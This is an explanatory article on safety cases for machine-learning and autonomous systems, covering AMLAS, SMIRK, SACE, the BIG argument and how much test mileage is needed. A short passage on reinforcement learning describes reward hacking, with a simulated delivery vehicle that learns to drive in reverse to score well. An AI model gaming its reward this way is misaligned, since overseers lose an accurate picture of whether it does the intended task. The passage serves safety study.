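A perfect match scores 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Testers count a detection as correct if its IoU is above a chosen level. They can then calculate precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs that it finds. Mean average precision combines the two in one score between 0 and 1. In the example, the detector must score at least 0.90 for stop signs. A second requirement, for robustness, is that it reach the same score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for signs that are partly hidden or damaged.

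Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, but their example relies on one. Two detectors with the same score may differ in how often they miss signs or report ones that are not there. The team therefore must show that a score of 0.90 guarantees the three original requirements.

For the position requirement, the paper proposes showing that a box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This is backwards, because safety depends on showing that every box that passes the test stays within the limit. A box that is centred on the sign but 10% too small in each direction still has an IoU of 0.81. If the car judges distance from a sign's apparent size, it would use that box to place a sign 80 metres away almost 9 metres too far away. AMLAS gives the team a chance to catch such mistakes by requiring it to validate its measurable requirements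 through expert review or simulation before moving on.

### Requirements for the pictures

In stage 3 the team writes requirements for the pictures, which stand in for a written description of a stop sign. AMLAS groups them under four headings, and the example has at least one requirement for each:

- **Relevance:** The pictures must be representative of those from the car's own camera, and the signs in them must be ones found on British roads.
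- **Completeness:** The pictures must cover every viable combination of the conditions in the robustness requirement.
- **Accuracy:** Each box drawn by a person must contain the entire stop sign, even where something hides part of it.
- **Balance:** There must be equal numbers of pictures of every sign in the Highway Code.

Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations before the team removes those that cannot occur.

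The team has to fix or justify several shortcomings in the example's pictures. They come from a different camera, which the team accepts because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. They also come from Germany, so the team removes signs that Britain does not use. This does not add any missing British signs, and most signs in the remaining pictures stand on the right of the road instead of the left. Some wildlife warnings are rare, so the team merges them into one class, which balances the data only by changing which signs it counts as separate. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. This is sensible if synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does, which the team would need to test.

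The team divides the pictures into three sets. Developers train the detector on the development data and compare versions of it on the internal test data, but they have no access to the verification data. The team then explains in a report why data of this kind should be enough to produce a safe detector. This may be the hardest document in AMLAS to write convincingly, since there is no accepted rule for how many pictures of rain are enough. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data requirements among their open questions.

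### Training, independent tests and installation

In stage 4 the developers train many versions of the detector. In the example they choose YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, and start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. Several versions pass the internal tests. The developers choose one with the best trade-off, meaning that no other version has fewer misses without also having more false alarms. They record their reasons in a development log.

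An assessor has to judge the reasons given in the log, not just check that they are there. For instance, the use of YOLO in other self-driving projects is weak evidence that YOLO is safe in this car. Picking the best of many versions also favours one that happens to suit the internal test pictures.

Stage 5 guards against this by using the verification data, which people independent of the developers collect and control. These data do not need to be balanced. The testers look for realistic cases that may be hard for the detector, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They also add simulated fog to pictures until the detector's score drops below 0.90. In the paper's illustrative graph, this happens at a fog level of 0.5, and the team may argue that the detector is robust if normal driving never involves thicker fog. That argument requires working out how many metres of visibility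 a fog level of 0.5 corresponds to. For some networks, testers can prove mathematically that fog below a given level will not change the detector's output, but the proof covers only the pictures they examined and the kind of fog they modelled.

The testers' independence is easy to lose. If the detector fails and the developers fix it by studying the pictures it got wrong, those pictures are no longer unseen, and the next round of verification needs new ones.

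Stage 6 covers installation in the car. In the example, the small onboard computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's numbers less precisely and may make the detector less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware. The team also records its assumptions about the camera and the surroundings, and how the car will detect when one stops being true.

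Deployment can also reveal mistakes in stage 1. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that had applied AMLAS to an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Use of the system showed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to reopen the hazard analysis, which had not included this possibility.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

The stop-sign example does not describe a real detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a working component together with its complete safety case. The team, from Swedish companies and research institutions, believes this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The team published the software, the data and the safety case, and warns against ever using SMIRK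 in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this falls below four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the latest camera picture for a pedestrian. When it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the picture resembles the training data. It compresses the picture and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. If the result also passes a few simple rules for physical plausibility, the car brakes as hard as it can. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for objects that are not people, which the team considered dangerous because the driver could not counteract it.

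The team kept the operational design domain very small. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS required 34 separate documents, data sets and other items.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three, used two for internal tests, and kept the other three (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) for verification. Engineers from Infotiv ran the verification tests on 208,884 pictures. The tests were technically independent because Infotiv had taken no part in developing the model, though it was still a partner in the project it was checking.

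| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as first specified; 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

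Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The pedestrian detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector corrects this, but SMIRK then misses more pedestrians. For the fourth requirement, however, the specification calls for success in 99% of five-picture runs, while the results apply a limit equivalent to 97%. SMIRK with its anomaly detector meets only the looser limit.

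The published counts also show that the anomaly detector affected detection of the road worker far more than detection of children, whom the paper treats as the most troublesome group. SMIRK meets its main limits for children within 80 metres. Adding the detector increased the number of pictures in which SMIRK missed the road worker from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If the road worker appears in about a third of the close-range pictures, as the child does, SMIRK missed the road worker in more than 8% of the close-range pictures showing that figure. That would exceed the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets comfortably when the three figures are averaged. The likely cause is that the training data contained no road workers, so the anomaly detector classified the figure as unfamiliar.

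Such errors could matter because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. The tests of the complete system were more reassuring. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, aiming to include every pair of settings at least once. Four featured the road worker. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and SMIRK barely reduced the car's speed. SMIRK never braked for the cubes, cones and other shapes that the team used as false targets.

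Borg and colleagues admit several limits in their work on SMIRK. The simulator had few objects that could be mistaken for people, so the tests provide little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to a statue or a roadside advertisement. All the simulated children were boys and all the road workers were men. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road. The team also found the measurements hard to interpret. When the detector drew a box of the wrong size around a real pedestrian, the tests recorded a false detection, even though braking would have been the right response.

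### Components that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and finish training before they install it. In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of training under the name AMLAS-RL.

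The largest change is in stage 3. The system generates its own experience, so the team has no fixed set of pictures to inspect. Instead, it writes plans for training, internal testing and verification, and applies the four data headings to the simulator. Accuracy, for example, now means that the simulator must reproduce real physics. Stage 2 also changes. Unlike a stop-sign detector, a reinforcement learner may control the whole vehicle, so its safety requirements become much the same as the vehicle's.

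The reward is a new source of danger. Developers may reward the wrong thing by mistake, and the system may then earn a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted, known as reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse, which might endanger its load. They propose judging the vehicle by separate safety measurements and using the reward only to check whether it is learning.

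The paper tests the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones. In 500 random trials it met all three requirements, reaching the goal 60.8% of the time, hitting the obstacle 5.4% of the time, and spending an average of 15.5 steps in hazardous zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The vehicle's success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in hazardous zones rose to 23.5 steps. Because it failed two of the three requirements in these trials, the paper recommends going back to stage 3.

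The targeted trials served their purpose, but the random trials had not really shown that the vehicle was safe either. A result of 60.8% over 500 trials is too close to the 60% limit to establish that the true rate is above it. The requirement also states that the vehicle must stay below 20 steps on every mission, and an average of 15.5 steps does not show that it did.

### Cars that take instructions

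Some newer driving systems combine sign detection, scene understanding and steering in a single vision-language-action model. The model takes camera images and written or spoken language, such as a passenger's instruction to overtake, and produces driving actions, often with an explanation in words. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey of these models, warns that they may perceive objects that do not exist or misread traffic signals, and so brake unnecessarily or fail to detect a pedestrian.

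Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, build a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives in the CARLA simulator. Most of the team work at York University in Toronto, which is not connected with the University of York. The team starts with a standard automotive hazard analysis and considers what an instruction could lead to in nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They also list "safe events", in which the car should do as the passenger asks. They use this analysis to develop two new argument patterns, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to support the claim that it accepts safe ones.

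The patterns cover dangerous instructions, a hazard absent from the stop-sign example. Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but may be fatal if a child is standing behind the car. The claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions therefore depends on its ability to detect the child, so the safety case still needs the kind of perception evidence that AMLAS requires.

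The second pattern also mixes safety with usefulness. SimLingo is meant to accept safe instructions partly to avoid penalty points in the simulator, but a car that ignores a harmless request may be annoying without being dangerous.

Another weakness is that engineers using the method search the system's documentation only for evidence that supports each claim at the bottom of the argument. They are likely to find some. A stronger procedure would also have them search for defeaters, for example by trying ambiguous instructions. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work, along with tests on other driving systems.

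The University of York is studying a related problem in a project called SAFER-ADS, led by Simon Burton. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, awarded the project £460,000 in April 2025, according to the university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). Burton's team planned to use simulations to test what happens when engineers extend safety methods from narrow components, such as object classifiers, to AI with a broader role in driving. They also planned to write a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards. Burton said that current ways of verifying AI rely on potentially flawed data and lack the rigour that those standards require.

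SAFER-ADS is funded by ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and is a small part of it. The programme was originally meant to give AI quantitative safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. The SAFER-ADS announcement describes the project's plans, not its findings.

### Where the assumptions of AMLAS fail

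Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for conventional components such as image classifiers, not for generative AI such as large language models. The example of a carmaker building its driving software on a general-purpose model bought from another company shows why.

The carmaker may not know what data the supplier used. If so, it cannot show that the data were relevant, complete, accurate or balanced, and it cannot support most of the argument for stage 3. The evidence from stage 5 is also weaker, because the carmaker's verification pictures may have been in the supplier's training data. The carmaker can reduce this risk by recording new pictures after the supplier has finished training. It can also apply the data requirements to any further training it does itself. But it still would not know what the model learned earlier. The stop-sign example has a small version of this gap,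 because its developers start from a network trained for a truck and their data requirements do not cover the truck's pictures.

Stage 2 is harder when the task is open-ended. The stop-sign team can list six conditions and combine them, and each picture has a correct answer, but nobody can list everything a passenger might say. Experienced drivers may also disagree about the right response to an unusual request at a busy junction. Without an agreed answer, testers cannot calculate a measure like mean average precision.

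AMLAS also assumes that engineers can assign the component only some of the system's safety requirements. If one model does everything from processing camera images to steering, its requirements are those of the whole car, as Imrie and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

The carmaker can still apply other parts of AMLAS by tracing requirements back to hazards, having independent people run difficult tests, and repeating those tests on the installed system. York has also proposed a broader framework, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), meant to cover both narrow components and general-purpose AI. It may help engineers organise a larger argument, but they would still need a substitute for the missing evidence about data.

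### Whether AMLAS makes systems safer

There is good evidence that people can follow AMLAS. Borg and colleagues used it without York's help and published the result. Other teams have applied it to a satellite system that detects wildfires and to an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* cites these cases and offers a prototype software tool that assembles the safety case as engineers work.

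On its website, the centre also describes AMLAS as providing assurance that a system "will perform safely and as expected". The published cases do not establish this. SMIRK and the AMLAS-RL vehicle exist only in simulation, and the wildfire team first applied the method to a simulated mission. None of these studies compares components built with AMLAS against similar ones built without it. Paterson and colleagues are more cautious, describing "some evidence of applicability" and saying that further case studies will provide qualitative insights into whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case.

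In a direct test of AMLAS, several teams could build the same pedestrian detector on the same budget, some using AMLAS and others using ordinary good engineering practice. Independent testers could then count the dangerous faults left in each detector. The experiment would be expensive, because SMIRK's safety case was large even though its operating domain was tiny, but a small version with student or industrial teams should be affordable.

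Until someone runs such a test, the best argument for AMLAS is that it makes developers produce evidence that other people can check. SMIRK partly supports this. Its developers reported separate results for men, women and children as well as the overall averages, so an outsider can find the problem with the road worker. But the safety case had already been through the project's own inspections and an independent verification team, and it still concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

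## Arguing that the whole system is safe in its setting

A detector can meet its requirement and still be part of an unsafe vehicle. The campus shuttle could detect every cyclist on a roundabout but hit one because its decision software misjudged a gap. On an autonomous ship, the navigation software may steer well in a wide channel but, when the channel narrows, hand control to a crew who are not ready.

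On a hospital ward, AI software may be dangerous because it fits poorly with how staff work. Nurses normally wait for a written prescription before starting an intravenous drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to start at once and write the prescription later. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* gives this as an example of flexibility that AI could disrupt. Software that will not run without an electronic prescription would delay the patient's treatment, even if its dosing advice were accurate.

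An autonomous system also has no operator to deal with surprises. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) gives the example of trespassers, whom human-operated systems often handle better than robots do. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a developer who replaces the operator must argue that the system itself will stay safe under all anticipated conditions.

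### The eight stages of SACE

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's method for building this larger argument. SACE divides the work into eight stages, and the team fills in an argument pattern at the end of each one. York first issued the guidance in July 2022, and the July 2026 edition mainly revises the verification stage.

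| Stage | What the team has to establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | What the system will do autonomously, where, and which situations it will meet there |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Which combinations of situation and decision could cause harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How the whole system must behave to control those hazards |
| 4. Safety requirements | What each part must do to produce that behaviour |
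| 5. Design | Why the design can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Which dangers the design itself introduces, and how to deal with them |
| 7. Operation outside the context | How the system recognises that it has left its intended conditions, and how it limits the risk |
| 8. Verification | Whether the system meets its safety requirements |

Teams use SACE alongside ordinary safety engineering and return to earlier stages when they learn something new. They repeat stages 4 to 6 at each level of the design, from the whole machine down to its subsystems. When they assign a requirement to a machine-learning component, they use AMLAS instead.

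### A person round the corner

Hawkins and colleagues often use the example of a robot that delivers packages in an office. Suppose it reaches a right-angled corner as a visitor approaches from the other side.

In stage 1 the team records that the robot drives itself but people load it, and defines its operational design domain, which the guidance calls an operational domain model. If the team lists only "walls", it may overlook translucent walls, which some laser sensors cannot detect. Similarly, it may overlook children if it lists only "people". Nobody can write down every situation in a busy building, so the team asks experienced people to review its scenarios and checks the scenarios against records from robots already in use.

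In stage 2 the team breaks the encounter into steps and finds the points where the robot makes a decision. For each one it compares the real situation with what the robot believes. This is a shortened version of the guidance's analysis, with a person as the obstacle:

| Person in the path? | Does the robot believe so? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
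| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go round at a safe distance | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

The robot will hit the person at full speed if it fails to detect them, or if it detects them and carries on. SACE treats both as the same hazardous scenario: the robot is following its path, a person is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. A better detector would prevent missed detections but not bad decisions. The team can also estimate how severe the harm would be. An adult might get a bruise where a small child would break a bone, and a wet floor could make either collision worse.

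Stage 3 turns the hazard into a requirement. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre a second, takes 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.9 metres to stop. If the corner hides people until they are 1.5 metres away, that seems enough, but the visitor is walking too. At 1.4 metres a second, the visitor meets the robot after about 0.6 seconds, when it is still moving at nearly 0.8 metres a second. For the robot to stop first, its speed v must satisfy:

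0.4v + v²/2 + 1.4 × (0.4 + v) < 1.5

The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the visitor walks in the meantime. The robot's speed must therefore be below about 0.46 metres a second. To leave some margin, the team might write, "While the robot is within 2 metres of a blind corner, the robot shall travel at no more than 0.3 metres a second." The figures and the requirement are invented, but the wording follows a format that the guidance recommends. Improving the onboard detector would not solve this problem, because it cannot see through the wall.

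The requirement describes the behaviour of the whole robot, as it must at this stage of SACE. In stage 4 the team divides it into requirements for the parts. The map must mark every blind corner, the positioning system must locate the robot accurately, the speed controller must keep the robot within the limit, and the detector must report a person quickly enough for the robot to react in 0.4 seconds. These requirements can still leave something out. If the building's managers put up a new partition and nobody updates the map, every part may work as specified while the robot takes a blind corner at full speed.

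### Design, failures and leaving the intended conditions

In stage 5 the team justifies its design decisions, particularly any backup parts and monitors. A second identical camera adds little protection against glare, because the same light may blind both. A separate monitor could check the robot's speed near corners. Monitoring the detector is harder because nobody supplies the correct answer for each picture while the robot is working.

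In Stage 6, engineers look for new dangers in the chosen design. They go through each part with guide words such as "less" (the robot detects fewer objects than are there) and "part of" (it detects only part of an object). Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks right. In one of their examples, a shuttle's cameras give the wrong distance to the footpath in strong, low sunlight. The team might add a different sensor or restrict when the shuttle runs, and must then repeat the analysis in case the change causes a new failure.

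Stage 7 covers what happens when the system leaves its operational design domain, perhaps because the weather changes. The system must first detect that it has left. A farm robot approved for rain but not for snow may be unable to classify sleet. A car without a suitable rain gauge might use the sensor that controls its automatic wipers. Engineers can also build in a margin, for example by setting a drone's wind limit at 12 km/h when the real limit is 15 km/h.

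The system then needs a way to reduce the risk. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise, but a car cannot change the weather. Handing control to a person may be riskier than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can take around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 110 km/h, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time. People who seldom take control also lose practice, and they are most likely to have to take over in difficult conditions. The team may instead define a "reduced operating domain", with tighter limits for use after a fault. A shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors could then carry its passengers slowly to a safe place.

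Stage 8 is verification, in which the team chooses a combination of tests, simulation and mathematical proof and justifies why it is enough.

The top claim in the argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but all the activities in SACE take place before deployment, so the operator needs other methods to keep the claim true. SACE also deals with one system at a time. It covers a robot's encounters with other machines, but not the additional risks of several robots working as a team.

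### People in 22 demonstrator projects

Handover is only one way people affect the safety of an autonomous system. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed how 22 demonstrator projects, all supported by York's earlier programme, had dealt with the human side. Seven were in health and social care, four in the car industry, three in shipping and eight in other sectors. The reviewers looked for where each project had taken a human-centred approach, then judged where such an approach would have helped. They use "human-centred" to mean studying how people, tasks, technology and organisations affect one another, so a product does not qualify just because people use it.

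They conclude that only one project, ASSIST, applied a method for understanding the wider work system. ASSIST adapted an AI platform for the Welsh ambulance service. Its researchers used observations and interviews to study the staff, their tasks and tools, their surroundings and the organisation before making recommendations about the AI.

Consulting users and other interested groups was more common. A care-robot project, for example, surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users. Another project, which predicted how drivers would take over from an automated car, described its framework as human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagree because the project concentrated on the interaction between driver and car. For a project on fruit-picking robots, they could not tell whether the hazard analysis had considered the full system, and thought it might have missed some hazards. They also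 warn that mariners who move from running one ship to supervising several from shore may lose skills and become overloaded.

The figure of one project in 22 may be too low. The paper also describes a medication project that studied the clinical system instead of the technology, and a driving project that used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a technique for modelling how people and technology work together. Preston and colleagues do not explain why they did not count these two projects. They also did not test whether a wider study would have revealed hazards that a project missed. As York researchers, they might have been lenient towards York's programme, but they are also developing a human-centred framework and so have an interest in finding a need for one. Even so, the review gives good reason to ask any developer who, if anyone, has studied the people around a system, and how.

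### The BIG argument and PRAISE

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, although it is one of the hardest things to settle. Hawkins and colleagues cite a Law Commission public consultation on self-driving cars in which none of the three standards offered won majority support. The standards were a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver.

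York's balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument, which first appeared in March 2025, puts an ethical argument above SACE to deal with such questions. "Balanced" means the developer weighs safety against other values, such as privacy. "Integrated" means the case connects its reasoning about ethics, the system and the component, so that a reader can trace a technical measurement back to a harm. "Grounded" means the case follows established safety practice, including deriving requirements from hazards.

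The paper illustrates integration with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The first version recommended changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Developers therefore added a penalty to the quantity that the system minimises in training:

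λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero up to the limit and grows beyond it, and λ sets its weight. The developers also gave the system information about relative dose changes. After retraining, it recommended large dose changes in 8% of cases, which is a big improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. This result does not show that patients would do better.

The ethical part of BIG is the Principles-based Ethics Assurance argument (PRAISE), which Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) developed in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. It has four main parts, based on principles from medical ethics. In the first three, the developer argues that the system does good, avoids unjustified harm, and does not unduly restrict people's control over their own lives. The fourth, justice, combines these in the claim that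 the benefits, remaining risks and restrictions are shared equitably among everyone affected. No group may bear only the risks, and the system must not entrench existing inequalities. Transparency supports all four parts because people need to be able to see a decision in order to challenge it.

### Recording a trade-off

One of the paper's examples is a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed at home. It monitors the user and can contact a support team. A constant video link would let the team respond quickly to a fall, but strangers would see the user undressed. Without video, the user would have privacy but might lie on the floor for longer after a fall.

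Suppose the developer chooses a compromise, in which the robot opens a video link only if it detects a possible fall and the user does not answer within 20 seconds. The justice part of the argument might record:

- **Claim:** The delay in getting help and the occasional loss of privacy are justified for people who use the robot.
- **Benefit:** Users can dress without a carer in the room.
- **Remaining risk:** Help arrives later than it would with constant video, and the robot may miss a fall.
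- **Restriction:** A user who cannot answer cannot refuse the video.
- **Evidence:** Trials of response times, and interviews with users, including some who rejected the robot.
- **Defeater:** Deaf users may not hear the robot's question, so they would lose their privacy more often than others.

The defeater might lead the developer to add a flashing light. The 20-second limit then becomes a requirement in the SACE argument, and the fall detector gets its own requirements under AMLAS. If someone later shortens the wait to 10 seconds, the record shows that this is a decision about privacy as well as engineering.

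The same person gains and loses from this compromise, which makes it easier to defend. If the operator instead chose constant video because that required fewer staff, the operator would gain while the user lost privacy. The justice argument is meant to expose such arrangements.

### General-purpose models

The robot might also use another company's large language model to talk to the user. BIG has a separate argument for general-purpose models, which developers build without a particular final system in mind. The argument's top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The controls may include evidence that the model behaves in a trustworthy way, or oversight by another AI system that there is good reason to trust.

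York adapted this structure from a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues for advanced AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Those safety cases mostly concern large-scale dangers, such as help with making weapons. BIG adds a requirement that anyone who puts the model into a product must also argue that it is safe there, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still give a patient bad advice about a drug.

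This division of work is sensible, but BIG only shows where the argument lacks evidence about a supplier's training data, and does not replace that evidence. BIG also describes research on arguments for general-purpose models as early-stage and not yet independently scrutinised.

### Objections to the combined argument

Testing can show how often a fall detector misses a fall, but not whether giving up some privacy for faster help is fair. "The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" acknowledges that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. It suggests one in which specialists and affected people agree on rules for particular situations, and software checks the rules for conflicts. The software might find that one rule has the robot open the curtains while another forbids it, but people would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

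Those on York's side reply that safety has always involved value judgements. They are right, since judging "gross disproportion" in the ALARP test is one. However, a court can settle a dispute about ALARP, and PRAISE has no equivalent legal test. The University of York suggests that PRAISE could be a "gold standard" for ethics assurance, but a more realistic use is to make a developer's judgements visible enough for others to challenge. *Ethics in conversation*, by Kaas, Porter and colleagues, applies PRAISE to Dora, an AI voice agent that telephones NHS patients after operations. The findings are interim, and one of the team works for Dora's developer, Ufonia.

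The size of the argument is a more practical problem. SACE alone has 31 activities and about 50 labelled inputs and outputs, and the team repeats some of them at each level of the design. AMLAS adds more for each learned component, such as the 34 items for SMIRK. The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases acknowledges this complexity and proposes dividing the argument into modules and requiring more detail only where the system is more dangerous or unfamiliar. Ethicists, clinicians and programmers can then each review the modules they understand, but somebody still has to check the connections between them. The robot's blind corner, for example, involves the map, the brakes and the habits of people in the building.

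According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025), participants at a York symposium agreed that AI should not develop safety arguments, even though it would save labour, because a mistake could have serious consequences. They also wanted engineers to consider whether a system needs AI at all before starting AMLAS. Leaving out an unnecessary learned component may be the easiest way to keep a safety case short.

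There are also few complete examples. The BIG paper draws its examples from separate systems, including the dressing robot, a drone, a wildfire satellite and the sepsis system, and does not follow any one of them through every layer. The 2026 SACE guidance still refers to fuller case studies as planned. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* says that organisations in several sectors are using SACE and AMLAS, and points to examples in its online collection. Those examples help to show that the separate methods are usable, but they do not test the whole combination. Lloyd's Register Foundation was therefore premature in calling BIG "sustainable, scalable and practical" in *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

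"The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" is more cautious about safety cases than its funder. It calls the need for case studies urgent and concedes that organisations have adopted safety cases because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

### A proposal for AI systems in general

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They argue that traditional safety cases depend on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers often discover what a generative model can do only after training it. The supplier may also change the model without telling the company that uses it.

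They classify claims, arguments and evidence into reusable types and provide templates for combining them. Four patterns address recurring difficulties: newly discovered capabilities, the lack of a correct answer to test against, continual updates, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. When there is no correct answer, for instance, a developer may argue that the AI adds no more risk than the people or software it replaces.

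For the office robot, that might mean comparing its injury rate with that of staff pushing trolleys. The comparison is useful, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that it may not settle whether the robot is safe enough, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one. The robot could also have a low average injury rate and still endanger children at blind corners. SACE is better at finding such dangers, because it begins with the setting and the decisions the robot makes there. The Australian proposal gives more help with updates, which SACE largely leaves to others.

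The two approaches also overlap. Lee and colleagues include arguments based on ethical norms and cite PRAISE as an earlier example. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for government contracts, where a mistake could be unfair or expensive but is unlikely to injure anyone, so it provides little evidence about robots or ships. The developer of a dressing robot that uses a supplier's language model could use SACE to find the hazards and the Australian patterns to decide what evidence to collect again each time the supplier changes the model.

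## Test evidence: driving records, simulation and formal proof

The right mix of tests, simulation and mathematical proof for the last stage of SACE depends on the claim being made. Driving records come from real roads, but serious accidents are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to provide much evidence about them. Engineers can simulate dangerous situations as often as they like, but the results are useful only if the simulator behaves like the real world. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, including cases that nobody thought to test, but the model may leave out something that causes accidents in practice.

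### How many miles are enough

Suppose a driverless fleet has covered n miles without a fatal crash, and its true rate is r fatal crashes per mile. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare events. The chance of seeing none is:

P(0) = e^(−rn)

A fleet with a high crash rate is unlikely to produce a long clean record. A statistician can therefore reject any rate that would give such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

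n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

A single death raises the required mileage. The chance of no more than one death must now be 5%, so e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05, which gives rn ≈ 4.74, or about 435 million miles. After two deaths, the required mileage is about 578 million.

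Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The random variation in a Poisson count is roughly its square root, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety, as measured by deaths and injuries, through test-driving alone before release.

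By the end of June 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its own figures. That is almost exactly the mileage in the first calculation, but it does not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The calculation requires a record without deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The national death rate also includes motorways and rural roads, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets.

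The growth of the fleet does not undermine Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release either, because Waymo collected most of these miles while running a taxi service, after the decision to release. In a country whose road death rate is half the American one, the same calculation requires twice the mileage.

### Starting from a prior belief

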